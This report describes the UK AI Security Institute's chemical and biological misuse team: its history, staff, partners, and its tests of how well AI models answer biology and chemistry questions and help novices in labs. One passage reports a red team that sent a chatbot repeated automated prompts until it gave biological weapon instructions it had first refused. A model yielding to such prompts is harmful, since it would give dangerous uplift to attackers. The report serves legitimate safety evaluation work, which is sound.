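# The Chemical and Biological Misuse team of the UK AI Security Institute

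## What is the Chem-Bio team, and whom does it work with?

The Chem-Bio team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how far advanced AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and which safeguards might prevent that. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the team is part of the civil service. The team has around 20 people, according to AISI's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, a job advert online by May 2026. The whole institute had roughly 100 staff that month, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

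### Why governments worry

Making a chemical or biological weapon has always taken specialist training, and few people who have the training want to make one. An AI model that explains advanced biology to anyone who asks could weaken that protection. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how biosecurity specialists first divided the problem in two. Chatbots would "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge, while biological AI tools, which are specialised models trained on biological data, would "raise the ceiling" for experts. The best-known of these tools is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The three writers think this division is already breaking down, because AI agents that write code could modify or build such tools for people who lack the skill. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, also warned on 13 October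 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

Most of the knowledge in question is dual-use: it serves legitimate science as well as harm, so a government cannot simply ask developers to remove it all from their models. The government needs to know the uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. *Long-Form Tasks*, a methods report by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink that AISI published in late 2024, describes the direct way to measure this. Researchers give one group of people a model and a control group only the internet, set both the same task and time limit (sometimes weeks), and compare the results. The most informative version takes place in a wet lab, where people handle real biological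 or chemical materials. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, so a model trained on the literature may still be unable to pass it on.

### From a taskforce to a team

AISI began as a taskforce in the science department. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said the risks it meant to evaluate included AI that writes software well enough to threaten cybersecurity and AI that models biology well enough to "escalate biosecurity threats". Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. By October 2023 the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, and Hogarth (2023), the technology investor who chaired it, listed biosecurity first among their fields.

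In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the Taskforce into a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified a state body partly by arguing that only governments could test for national security risks, because the tests need "access to very sensitive knowledge". This is true of tests that check a model's answers against classified knowledge of how weapons work, but outside groups build other biosecurity tests, and AISI has since written one jointly with a non-profit.

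Three months later, Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), named two workstreams on misuse, one on cyber offence and the other on "chemical and biological capabilities". Both were to assess how far AI lowers the barriers for human attackers.

The second workstream became the Chemical and Biological Misuse team, though its name varied at first. One AISI advert, online by January 2025, used both "Bio-Chem work stream" and "Chem-Bio workstream lead". A month later it was the "Chem/Bio Team", and it has since been called "Chem-Bio". At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. *UK AI Security Institute established*, by the defence trade body ADS, lists chemical and biological weapons first among the risks that the new name was meant to stress.

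### A widening remit

The job adverts are the best public guide to what the team does, and they show it taking on more with each round of hiring. In January 2025 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models* to run a stream on specialised models (as distinct from chatbots) and develop tests and technical safeguards for them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has pressed for the same work, recommending that AISI research ways to make biological tools refuse dangerous inputs or restrict some capabilities to some users.

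By February 2025 the AI Safety Institute was also hiring for a group that studies human behaviour. The group's programme combined online studies, randomised laboratory trials and projects inside organisations, and covered both experts and novices.

The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* advert, online by October 2025, added three tasks: helping to define which AI capabilities indicate increased risk, studying how universities and companies use AI tools, and considering what a chatbot should refuse. The new hire would also criticise developers' own safety assessments and work with AISI's Safeguards teams, for instance on testing the classifiers that screen chemical and biological requests. In May 2026, The New York Times watched the neighbouring red team, led by Xander Davies, test such defences. The team sent a chatbot one automated prompt after another until it gave instructions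 for a biological weapon that it had at first refused to provide.

In 2026 the team shifted its emphasis towards AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, a job listing from the AI Security Institute (AISI), includes general agents, science agents, and chemical and biological models among the workstreams that need engineering support. Another AISI listing, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, is for a researcher who would find out whether biological models' good results on a computer hold up in experiments, and whether access controls, monitoring or limits inside the model can contain the dangerous ones. AISI planned to "hugely scale" the team's evaluations over the following twelve months.

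AISI now says the team studies AI capabilities in "science R&D" as well as chemical and biological misuse. This is a wider brief than the one Hogarth gave in 2024, but it is hard to avoid, because a test of whether a model can plan a difficult experiment measures its usefulness to both medical researchers and attackers.

### What AISI says about its aims

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) lists three ways its research should have an impact: informing government decision-makers, turning findings into international standards, and serving as an independent technical partner to AI companies. One of the agenda's six risk domains is "Dual-use Science", which it defines as the risks from AI systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks, and the misuse associated with them.

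AISI then says in a footnote that it is withholding the details. The rest of the agenda is much more detailed. On cyber misuse, for example, AISI describes its methods, its plans and the number of automated tests it has built (more than 80). On chemistry and biology it gives only the definition, so readers cannot tell from the agenda which weapons scenarios the team has in mind or how it ranks them.

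On 26 October 2026, AISI published two blog posts labelled "Chem-Bio". One assessed whether developers can make an open protein model safer by filtering its training data. The other was about ReproBAIT, a test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. Both deal with specialised tools and their safeguards, which are presumably easier to discuss in public than a chatbot's knowledge of particular chemical or biological agents.

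### Who works there

The AI Security Institute's *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio*, online by September 2026, describes a mix of staff that is unusual for a government office: machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and long-standing policy specialists. The team needs engineers to run models through large sets of questions and virologists to recognise when a fluent answer would fail in the lab. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* makes that judgement the core of the job and calls for someone who can reason about tacit knowledge and "real-world bottlenecks".

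Most of these posts involve secret information. Several of the 2026 adverts require Security Check clearance, for which candidates should normally have lived in the UK for five years. The virologist and the biological-models researcher must also pass Developed Vetting, a deeper check that typically calls for about ten years' residence. AISI wanted Developed Vetting for its technical lead in January 2025, but the advert for a co-lead mentions only Security Check clearance, so more senior posts do not always need the higher level. The engineering lead's duties include building up the team's access to secure computers and working "across classification systems", so some of the research almost certainly takes place on classified networks.

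These rules shrink an already small pool of candidates. AISI reserves several of the posts for UK nationals. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, while The New York Times reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

Few of the team's members are publicly named. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) lists seven authors from AISI: Tolga Dur, Steph Suddell, Timo Flesch, Mahmoud Ghanem, Giles Harper-Donnelly, Sophie Rose and Jake Pencharz. Their co-authors come from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The paper does not mention the team, but AISI files the work under Chem-Bio. Pencharz and Flesch also wrote the 2024 methods report with Jonas Sandbrink. According to the European Leadership Network, Sandbrink had previously been a biological security adviser at the Cabinet Office and advised Google DeepMind on biosecurity.

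AISI's adverts describe the team's leaders but don't name them. In early 2025 the lead was "an established expert in biosecurity", and by 2026 the team had more than one lead. The co-lead reports to the deputy director of AISI's Research Unit. Nate Burnikell was deputy director before becoming chief strategy officer, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell* biography.

### Dstl and other government partners

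The obvious partner within government is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research agency, whose scientists work on chemical and biological defence at Porton Down in Wiltshire. Only a few sentences about the partnership are public. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it promised that AISI would work with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). In its research agenda, AISI names Dstl as a partner, together with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and "the national security community", and credits these partnerships with "deep insight into existing threats". In its 2026 adverts for scientists, AISI lists experience at Dstl or the UK Health Security Agency, the public health body, as an advantage.

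None of this shows what each partner contributes. Probably, Dstl and the intelligence agencies provide knowledge of real weapons and adversaries, much of it classified, while AISI provides machine-learning staff and access to models before their release. This is an inference, though it would fit the founding document's argument for a state body. AISI has not said whether Dstl scientists write or grade its test questions, or whether they see the results before ministers do.

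It is also unclear where the team's laboratory work takes place. AISI's adverts mention "external wet-lab collaborations" and partner institutions, but do not identify a government laboratory that hosts the team's experiments. *Project Andromeda* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that the government has committed £580 million to a new biological defence laboratory and other modernisation at Dstl's Porton Down site. The team's 2026 adverts do not mention the site, and there is no good reason to count the new laboratory among the team's resources.

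More is known about partners outside government. In his 2024 report, Hogarth named FutureHouse and Pattern Labs among more than 20 organisations helping AISI build tests across all its subjects. SecureBio took part in ReproBAIT.

### Who decides what counts as dangerous

AISI has no regulatory power, so the team cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its parent department does not decide how much chemical or biological capability is too much either. On 14 January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at the science department, gave the same answer to two written parliamentary questions from 2 January about whether the government had set thresholds for weapons-related capabilities in frontier models.

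Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, assigned responsibility for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including defining "thresholds for harm", to the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence. The science department does not set thresholds in other departments' areas. AISI researches the risks, advises on technical mitigations and gives the other departments supporting evidence, such as its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

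Narayan said who would define a threshold but not whether anyone had, which was what the questioner most wanted to know. The answer also seems slightly inconsistent with the October 2025 advert, in which AISI sought someone to lead the team's work on "defining key risk/capabilities thresholds". The two are compatible if the team works out which test results should cause alarm and the four departments decide whether to adopt its view. Even so, because four departments share responsibility, it is hard for outsiders to tell who would act on an alarming result and how fast.

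### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, a second body whose subject sounds similar to the Chem-Bio team's. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit that will use frontier AI to strengthen the country's defences against natural and man-made biological threats. Its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

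The government is putting in £100 million of the £300 million headline figure. The rest is mostly the use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own products. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI for biology, will collaborate on research.

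The Lab is part of a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which also includes Dstl, the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the life sciences industry. The Cabinet Office mentions AISI only as a model for recruiting technical talent and working with some autonomy, and does not list it as a partner.

The Chem-Bio team asks what a malicious person could do with an AI model and whether the safeguards would hold, while the Lab will use such models to build protection that works even if those safeguards fail. One practical reason to keep the jobs apart is that the Lab will depend on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models AISI tests, for a third or more of its budget. AISI does not rely on their credits to that extent, though it does need their cooperation because they give it access to their models voluntarily.

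The separation has a drawback, because the people designing detection systems and vaccines would benefit from knowing which kinds of misuse AI has made easier. Dstl works with both groups and is the most likely route for sharing that knowledge, though the government has not described such a route.

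## How good are AI models at chemistry and biology on the team's tests?

The best AI models overtook PhD-level scientists on AISI's written biology and chemistry questions during 2024, and on some tests closer to laboratory work by mid-2025. These scores are for models working alone, so they measure the quality of the answers, not what a person could do with them. AISI has published no scores for models released after October 2025.

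### The first results, May 2024

AISI ran its first published chemistry and biology tests in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a blog post from that May, gives the results for five publicly available models, which AISI did not name but called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

The team tested the models on more than 600 private questions written by experts. The basic biology questions had textbook answers, while the advanced biology and chemistry questions required knowledge from particular research papers or from lab experience. A fourth group covered how to automate biological work or contract it out. Some questions were phrased as a novice would ask them and contained a misconception that the model had to notice to answer properly. Others were phrased as if by an expert who wanted to work faster, with a lot of jargon and a narrow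 topic.

For comparison, AISI gave the questions to people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each answer. The panel was small. Two experts answered each basic biology question, three answered each chemistry and automation question, and eleven each answered a share of the advanced biology questions.

Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often, and Green was slightly weaker overall. Purple beat the experts on advanced biology questions that called for new experimental ideas. On questions about programming lab robots, models sometimes used commands that do not exist. The AI Security Institute concluded that people could obtain expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry from these models. It added that the questions tested "knowledge retrieval", not planning, and that its work gave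 no assurance that any model was safe or unsafe.

### How AISI marks an open question

AISI mostly avoids multiple-choice questions, although they would be much easier to mark. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that a model can find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, and that real users don't give a chatbot a list of options. AISI's questions therefore call for free-text answers, typically of 100 to 400 words. Each question comes with guidance that describes a correct, a partly correct and an incorrect answer.

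Another AI model does most of the marking. It reads the question, the guidance and the answer, then reasons step by step before choosing a grade. Refusals get a separate grade so that declining on safety grounds isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

AISI also tries to estimate what a highly skilled user could get from each model. It adjusts prompts and tools for each model separately, using practice questions that do not appear in the final test, and typically averages five answers per question. The scores are therefore probably higher than an ordinary user would get.

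In the May 2024 exercise, the grader rarely passed an answer that human experts had failed (less than 1% of the time), but it was much less reliable on partly correct answers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.8 between human experts but only 0.52 between the grader and the experts. A few months later, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reported typical values of 0.75 to 0.90 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. The grader seems to have improved, though the two statistics are not interchangeable. When AISI tests a much stronger model, or one from an unfamiliar family, it typically has experts mark 50 of the new model's answers per question set to check that the grader still works.

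Human scores need as much care as model scores, because experts who don't try make the models look better by comparison. AISI found that when it paid a base rate per answer and a bonus for correct ones, some people gave a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard. It now prefers to work with people it knows well. It also discusses the choice of comparison group in advance with the people who will use the results, so that both sides know whether a model that beats this group would be a cause for concern.

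### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In autumn 2024 AISI and its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. It was the first joint pre-deployment test they made public. Each institute ran its own tests, and all the biology results in US AISI and UK AISI (2024) are American, although people often cite them as AISI's. AISI published its results on hacking, software and safeguards in the same document, but said of its biology findings that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

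The American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. It chose five of the eight categories, with 1,166 questions in total: 600 on DNA and protein sequences, 244 on tables in research papers, 181 on figures, 108 on laboratory protocols and 33 on molecular cloning (copying and recombining pieces of DNA). It considered the questions on sequences, protocols and cloning most relevant to biological risk.

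PhD-level biologists had already answered LAB-Bench questions, and they could use software for those on sequences and cloning. The American institute therefore gave the model a Python environment for those two categories, with packages for analysing sequences and simulating cloning. Unlike the models, the biologists could also skip questions, so the institute gave them the score of a random guess for each one they skipped.

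With its tools, the new Sonnet did slightly better than the human experts on sequences, matched them on tables, and did significantly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. Without the tools, it fell well below the experts on sequences, but the tools had no clear effect on its cloning results. On sequences it also beat the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. That lead deserves some caution because the institutes had tuned their set-up mainly for the two Claude models.

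US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge that they had only a short time with the model and that real users would probably find ways to get more out of it. They add that multiple-choice tests can expose large gaps in a model's knowledge, but are a poor guide to whether an expert-level model can help with real laboratory work. The biology questions covered ordinary research, and none tested knowledge of biological weapons.

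US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, which followed in December 2024 and again had a biological part. The weakness in cloning did not last long. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested models released up to April 2025, and several matched or beat the experts on LAB-Bench's cloning questions.

### From short answers to whole protocols

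AISI designed its long-form tasks to test whether a model can plan an experiment, which it may be unable to do even if it answers hundreds of short questions well. The model has to write a full protocol (step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure), which would take a human expert several hours.

In a harmless example that Pencharz and colleagues describe, they asked models how to engineer a pesticide-resistant petunia without letting the new gene spread to other plants. Domain experts wrote a rubric with scores from 0 to 10, in which each level includes all the requirements of the levels below. The AI grader works upwards and stops at the first requirement that the protocol fails. To score 1, the model has to identify the enzyme that the pesticide attacks and put the resistant version in a part of the plant's genome that pollen rarely carries. Higher scores depend on laboratory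 detail and troubleshooting advice. AISI calls a protocol "feasible" if it scores 5 or above. A protocol that scores lower lacks something essential and would not work as written.

Under this scheme, one early omission can ruin the score of an otherwise excellent protocol, so the grader also gives partial credit for everything useful in the answer. AISI runs the grader ten times on each protocol and takes the median. It tests models with no outside information, with web search, and with relevant papers that experts picked. In some runs, the model can also revise its answer after general follow-up questions or criticism from a second copy of itself.

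On the petunia task, the AI grader rated 86% of the protocols from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 61%. The expert-picked papers improved Claude's results considerably but made little difference to o1-preview's, which suggests that o1-preview already had most of the information it needed.

Then human experts re-marked a small sample of the "feasible" protocols and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. Often the problem was the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The rubric required the model to name a specific vector, but the AI grader tended to accept a generic one. The experts applied the rubric strictly rather than using their own judgement, and Pencharz and colleagues wondered whether naming the vector matters much for success. The lower scores are a reason to doubt the 86%, but they do not prove that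 these protocols would have failed in the lab.

### The Trends Report

Until late 2025, AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI published the full *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). The report covers models from 2022 to October 2025 and remains the fullest public account of the team's tests.

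Besides findings on novices and on AI agents that design DNA, the AI Security Institute gives results for five tests that models take alone:

| Test | Human experts' score | When models first passed the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from text | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Second quarter of 2025, on two of the tasks |
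| Writing protocols | Not stated | By December 2025 |

The biology and chemistry sets each contain over 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. AISI made the questions hard on purpose, which is why specialists score below 50%.

AISI mostly reports results relative to the experts' scores, and says models now exceed the expert baseline by up to 60%. In biology the experts scored 38%, and a score 60% higher than that is 38 × 1.6, or about 61%. Adding the two percentages would wrongly give 98%. The best model therefore still lost nearly 40% of the marks, but this is a large improvement on 2022, when models were about 40% below the experts on the same scale, or at roughly 23%.

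The best models do even better at troubleshooting, where the question describes an experiment that has gone wrong. Experts scored 44%, and AISI reports that the most advanced systems scored almost 90% higher than that, or a little under 84%. By December 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested was beating the experts on these questions. Troubleshooting matters more for misuse than the general questions do, because Pencharz and colleagues had found that being unable to fix a failed experiment was likely a major bottleneck in real laboratory work.

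A written question, however, gives the model a clear description of the problem, and a novice may not know what to describe. AISI's image tests partly address this by combining pictures with questions a beginner would ask, such as which colonies are growing in a dish, whether a sample is contaminated or what an instrument's reading means. Until 2025, the models' answers were far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant lab. In the second quarter of that year, a model beat the experts on two of the tasks, which is one sign that photographs may now make up for some of what a beginner cannot put into words.

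The AI Security Institute (AISI) shows scores for writing protocols on three long-form tasks, one each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. The scale now runs from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 still means that an essential part is missing. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. They can write one in seconds and adapt the instructions to the reader's level of knowledge. AISI also reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols, but without the experts' own score it is hard to tell how good a protocol must be to beat a human's.

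### How much weight the scores can bear

AISI had people try a selection of these protocols in a wet lab, and reports that they proved feasible. This answers the most obvious objection to the petunia results, which is that a protocol can satisfy a rubric and still fail in practice. But AISI does not say how many protocols it tried, how it chose them or whether any failed. If it picked only the highest-scoring ones, the trial shows that a very high score indicates a feasible protocol, but leaves open whether a score of 5 does.

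AI judges marked the troubleshooting questions and the protocols, and the AI Security Institute says that checking the judges' quality remains a significant focus. Its report gives no updated figure for how often human experts disagree with them. A judge may credit a protocol with a step that is not there, or mark down a valid method missing from the rubric. The comparison with humans can still be fair if a lenient judge is equally lenient to models and humans, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no sign in 2024 that AI graders favoured their own outputs on the short questions. But protocols are much longer, and the large disagreement with experts appeared on those.

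The "experts" are also a fairly broad group. AISI's baseline for the question sets includes people with PhDs and "equivalent professionals", such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. That person may know a great deal about biological threats but have little recent lab practice. A model that beats the group's average has not necessarily beaten the best specialist on each question.

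Because AISI keeps its questions private, a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training, and a malicious reader cannot use the test to learn which problems matter. But outsiders also cannot judge whether the questions resemble the difficult steps in making a weapon or just difficult science. AISI doesn't name the models either, saying it wants to show trends and not rank companies. As a result, nobody outside can rerun a test on the same model or compare AISI's score with the one in the developer's system card, the document that reports a model's tests at release.

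AISI thinks it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task), does not give them as much computing time as they could use and does not always build special tools for them. It may also be understating the speed of progress. The charts place each model at its original release date, but for some models from before 2025 AISI tested an updated version. This makes the early scores look too high and the improvement since then look too slow.

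But AISI also acknowledges that a good score in a controlled test may not carry over to a real laboratory. In its summary, it describes knowledge alone as "far from sufficient" for a model to match the lab support that PhD researchers give. The models may therefore be less useful in practice than their scores suggest, even if they know more than the tests captured.

The best reason to believe the overall trend is that Justen, working outside government, found much the same. Justen ran 27 models from November 2022 to April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. The top score on the text-only part of a hard virology test more than quadrupled over that period, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. The questions and experts were different from AISI's, so AISI's result is unlikely to be just a product of how it wrote its questions or chose its baseline. But Justen's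 benchmarks are also written tests, so they cannot show what happens in a lab.

### Published results since December 2025

AISI said in the Trends Report that it aimed to publish regular editions, and that it would start to measure how well models form hypotheses, design experiments and predict their outcomes. Its list of blog posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, showed no second edition on 25 November 2026. The only posts on the list with the Chem-Bio label since the Trends Report were the two from 26 October on specialised biological tools, and neither updates the scores of general-purpose models on the question sets or the protocols.

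AISI has been much more open about hacking. During 2026 it published assessments of the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 by name. It has not explained the difference. Perhaps it considers even a named model's score in chemistry or biology too sensitive to publish, or perhaps the team has focused on agents and biological tools instead. Companies and ministers may well be receiving newer results in private.

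The 61% in biology is now more than a year old, and scores were rising steeply before October 2025, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the current level. AISI has since worked with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. It has published descriptions of how they behaved in cyber tests, but not their results on the biology questions.

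## What can novices and AI agents do with this knowledge?

AI models help novices a great deal with written tasks, but the largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, found only modest gains in hands-on work. AI agents working alone can rebuild some biological AI tools for about $20 an attempt if they have the original training data. None has clearly rebuilt the most complex tool in AISI's tests.

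### AISI's studies of novices

AISI's best-known figure is about viral recovery, which means producing live virus from its genetic material. AISI reports that non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for this had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

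AISI gives this result in a single sentence of its Trends Report. It leaves out how many people took part, how it divided them into groups, how long they had, which models they used, whether the safeguards were on and what share of each group succeeded. Presumably AISI graded the protocols with the same kind of rubric as its long-form tasks.

AISI also briefly reports that, in internal studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for people without a model, so this does not show that the model helped. The link between interaction and success is also hard to interpret, because keen people may both ask more questions and do better work.

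### What 4.7 times the odds means

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported the result as "almost five times more likely", which is a different claim because the result is about odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the chance of success.

AISI has not published the share of the internet group that wrote a feasible protocol, but suppose it was 20%. That group's odds of success would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the AI group's odds would be 4.7 times that, or 1.175. Dividing odds by one plus the odds gives a probability, which here is 1.175 / 2.175, or about 54%. People with AI would therefore have succeeded 2.7 times as often, not 4.7 times. The ends of the confidence interval would give the AI group success rates of 41% and 66%.

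Because the base rate is missing, readers can't tell from the odds ratio what share of novices succeeded with AI. The same ratio could mean that 2% succeeded without AI and about 9% with it, or that 50% succeeded without AI and about 82% with it.

### The largest laboratory trial

The most detailed public evidence comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no lab experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. In one group, 77 participants could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

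Five tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: using a pipette accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The organisers set goals but supplied no protocols, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group had made each sample.

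The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) achieved this, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (80% compared with 62.5%). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success slightly less likely.

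Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as it did for AISI's protocol writers, about a quarter of the AI group would have finished, or 19 people instead of four. That would be 3.8 times the internet group's rate, which is above the 2.6 upper limit of the trial's confidence interval.

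The result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions, according to reflections by one of the trial's co-authors, published by the AI testing organisation METR (2026). He thinks current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. He also warns that such a trial may underestimate what people could do once they had learned to use the models well, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

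A smaller study gives weak evidence in the other direction. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with lab experience, to make bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With ten people, the difference could easily be luck, and the researchers helped anyone who got stuck.

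### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Novices' lack of tacit knowledge may explain the poor results in Active Site's trial. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique better by watching someone than by reading instructions. Los Alamos saw a more basic form of the problem in early trials, when a version of ChatGPT that could handle video often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

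In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, AISI's partner on ReproBAIT, argue that people rely too much on this barrier. They say a beginner can learn basic lab skills, such as pipetting and keeping samples sterile, in days with supervision or weeks without it, while the expert judgement needed to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

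Active Site's trial provides evidence for both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, a task people usually learn from a mentor, and the organisers had expected far fewer to succeed. But after eight weeks in a fully equipped lab, with materials in stock and some tasks simplified, 94% of all participants had not completed the three core tasks. Basic skills may be hard to combine even when each is quick to learn.

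The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. To test this, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the AI group's chats and lab notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the DNA assembly task closely. Before doing any lab work, participants had to solve a computational problem, which was to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them.

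The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right pieces, but many of them had requested wrong ones too. Their notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve people finished the task, which is 41% of those 29. The original count implied a success rate of 21%, which made the lab work look like the main obstacle.

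This correction is convincing, though 41% is the most favourable reading. The people who chose correctly may have been more able, and 17 of the 29 with a workable plan still did not succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which seems likely for this task. But their reanalysis involved no new lab work, so it does not show how many more people would finish with better advice.

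### Novices at a computer

If poor manual skill is part of what holds novices back, AI should help them more with tasks that require no manual work. Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio tested this with 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

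A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that the underlying scores were about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The improvement is large, but the assisted novices still got most problems wrong. (The 4.16 figure is probably another odds ratio or an adjusted estimate, since 17 is only 3.4 times 5.) The comparison with experts is also a little unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

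The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. Safeguards were rarely the reason, since about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

The studies conflict less than they appear to. AISI's protocol study and Zhang and colleagues' study both measured written answers, and a novice can leave much of that work to the model. In the lab, a person has to carry out the advice, notice when it is wrong and succeed at several tasks. The two outside studies both used OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models cannot explain why their results differ. Current models give better advice than the ones in either study, which matters more for what to expect now.

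AISI found that novices who used the model more did better in the lab, but Active Site found that heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Outsiders cannot tell why the results differ until AISI publishes its tasks and numbers.

### Agents that design DNA

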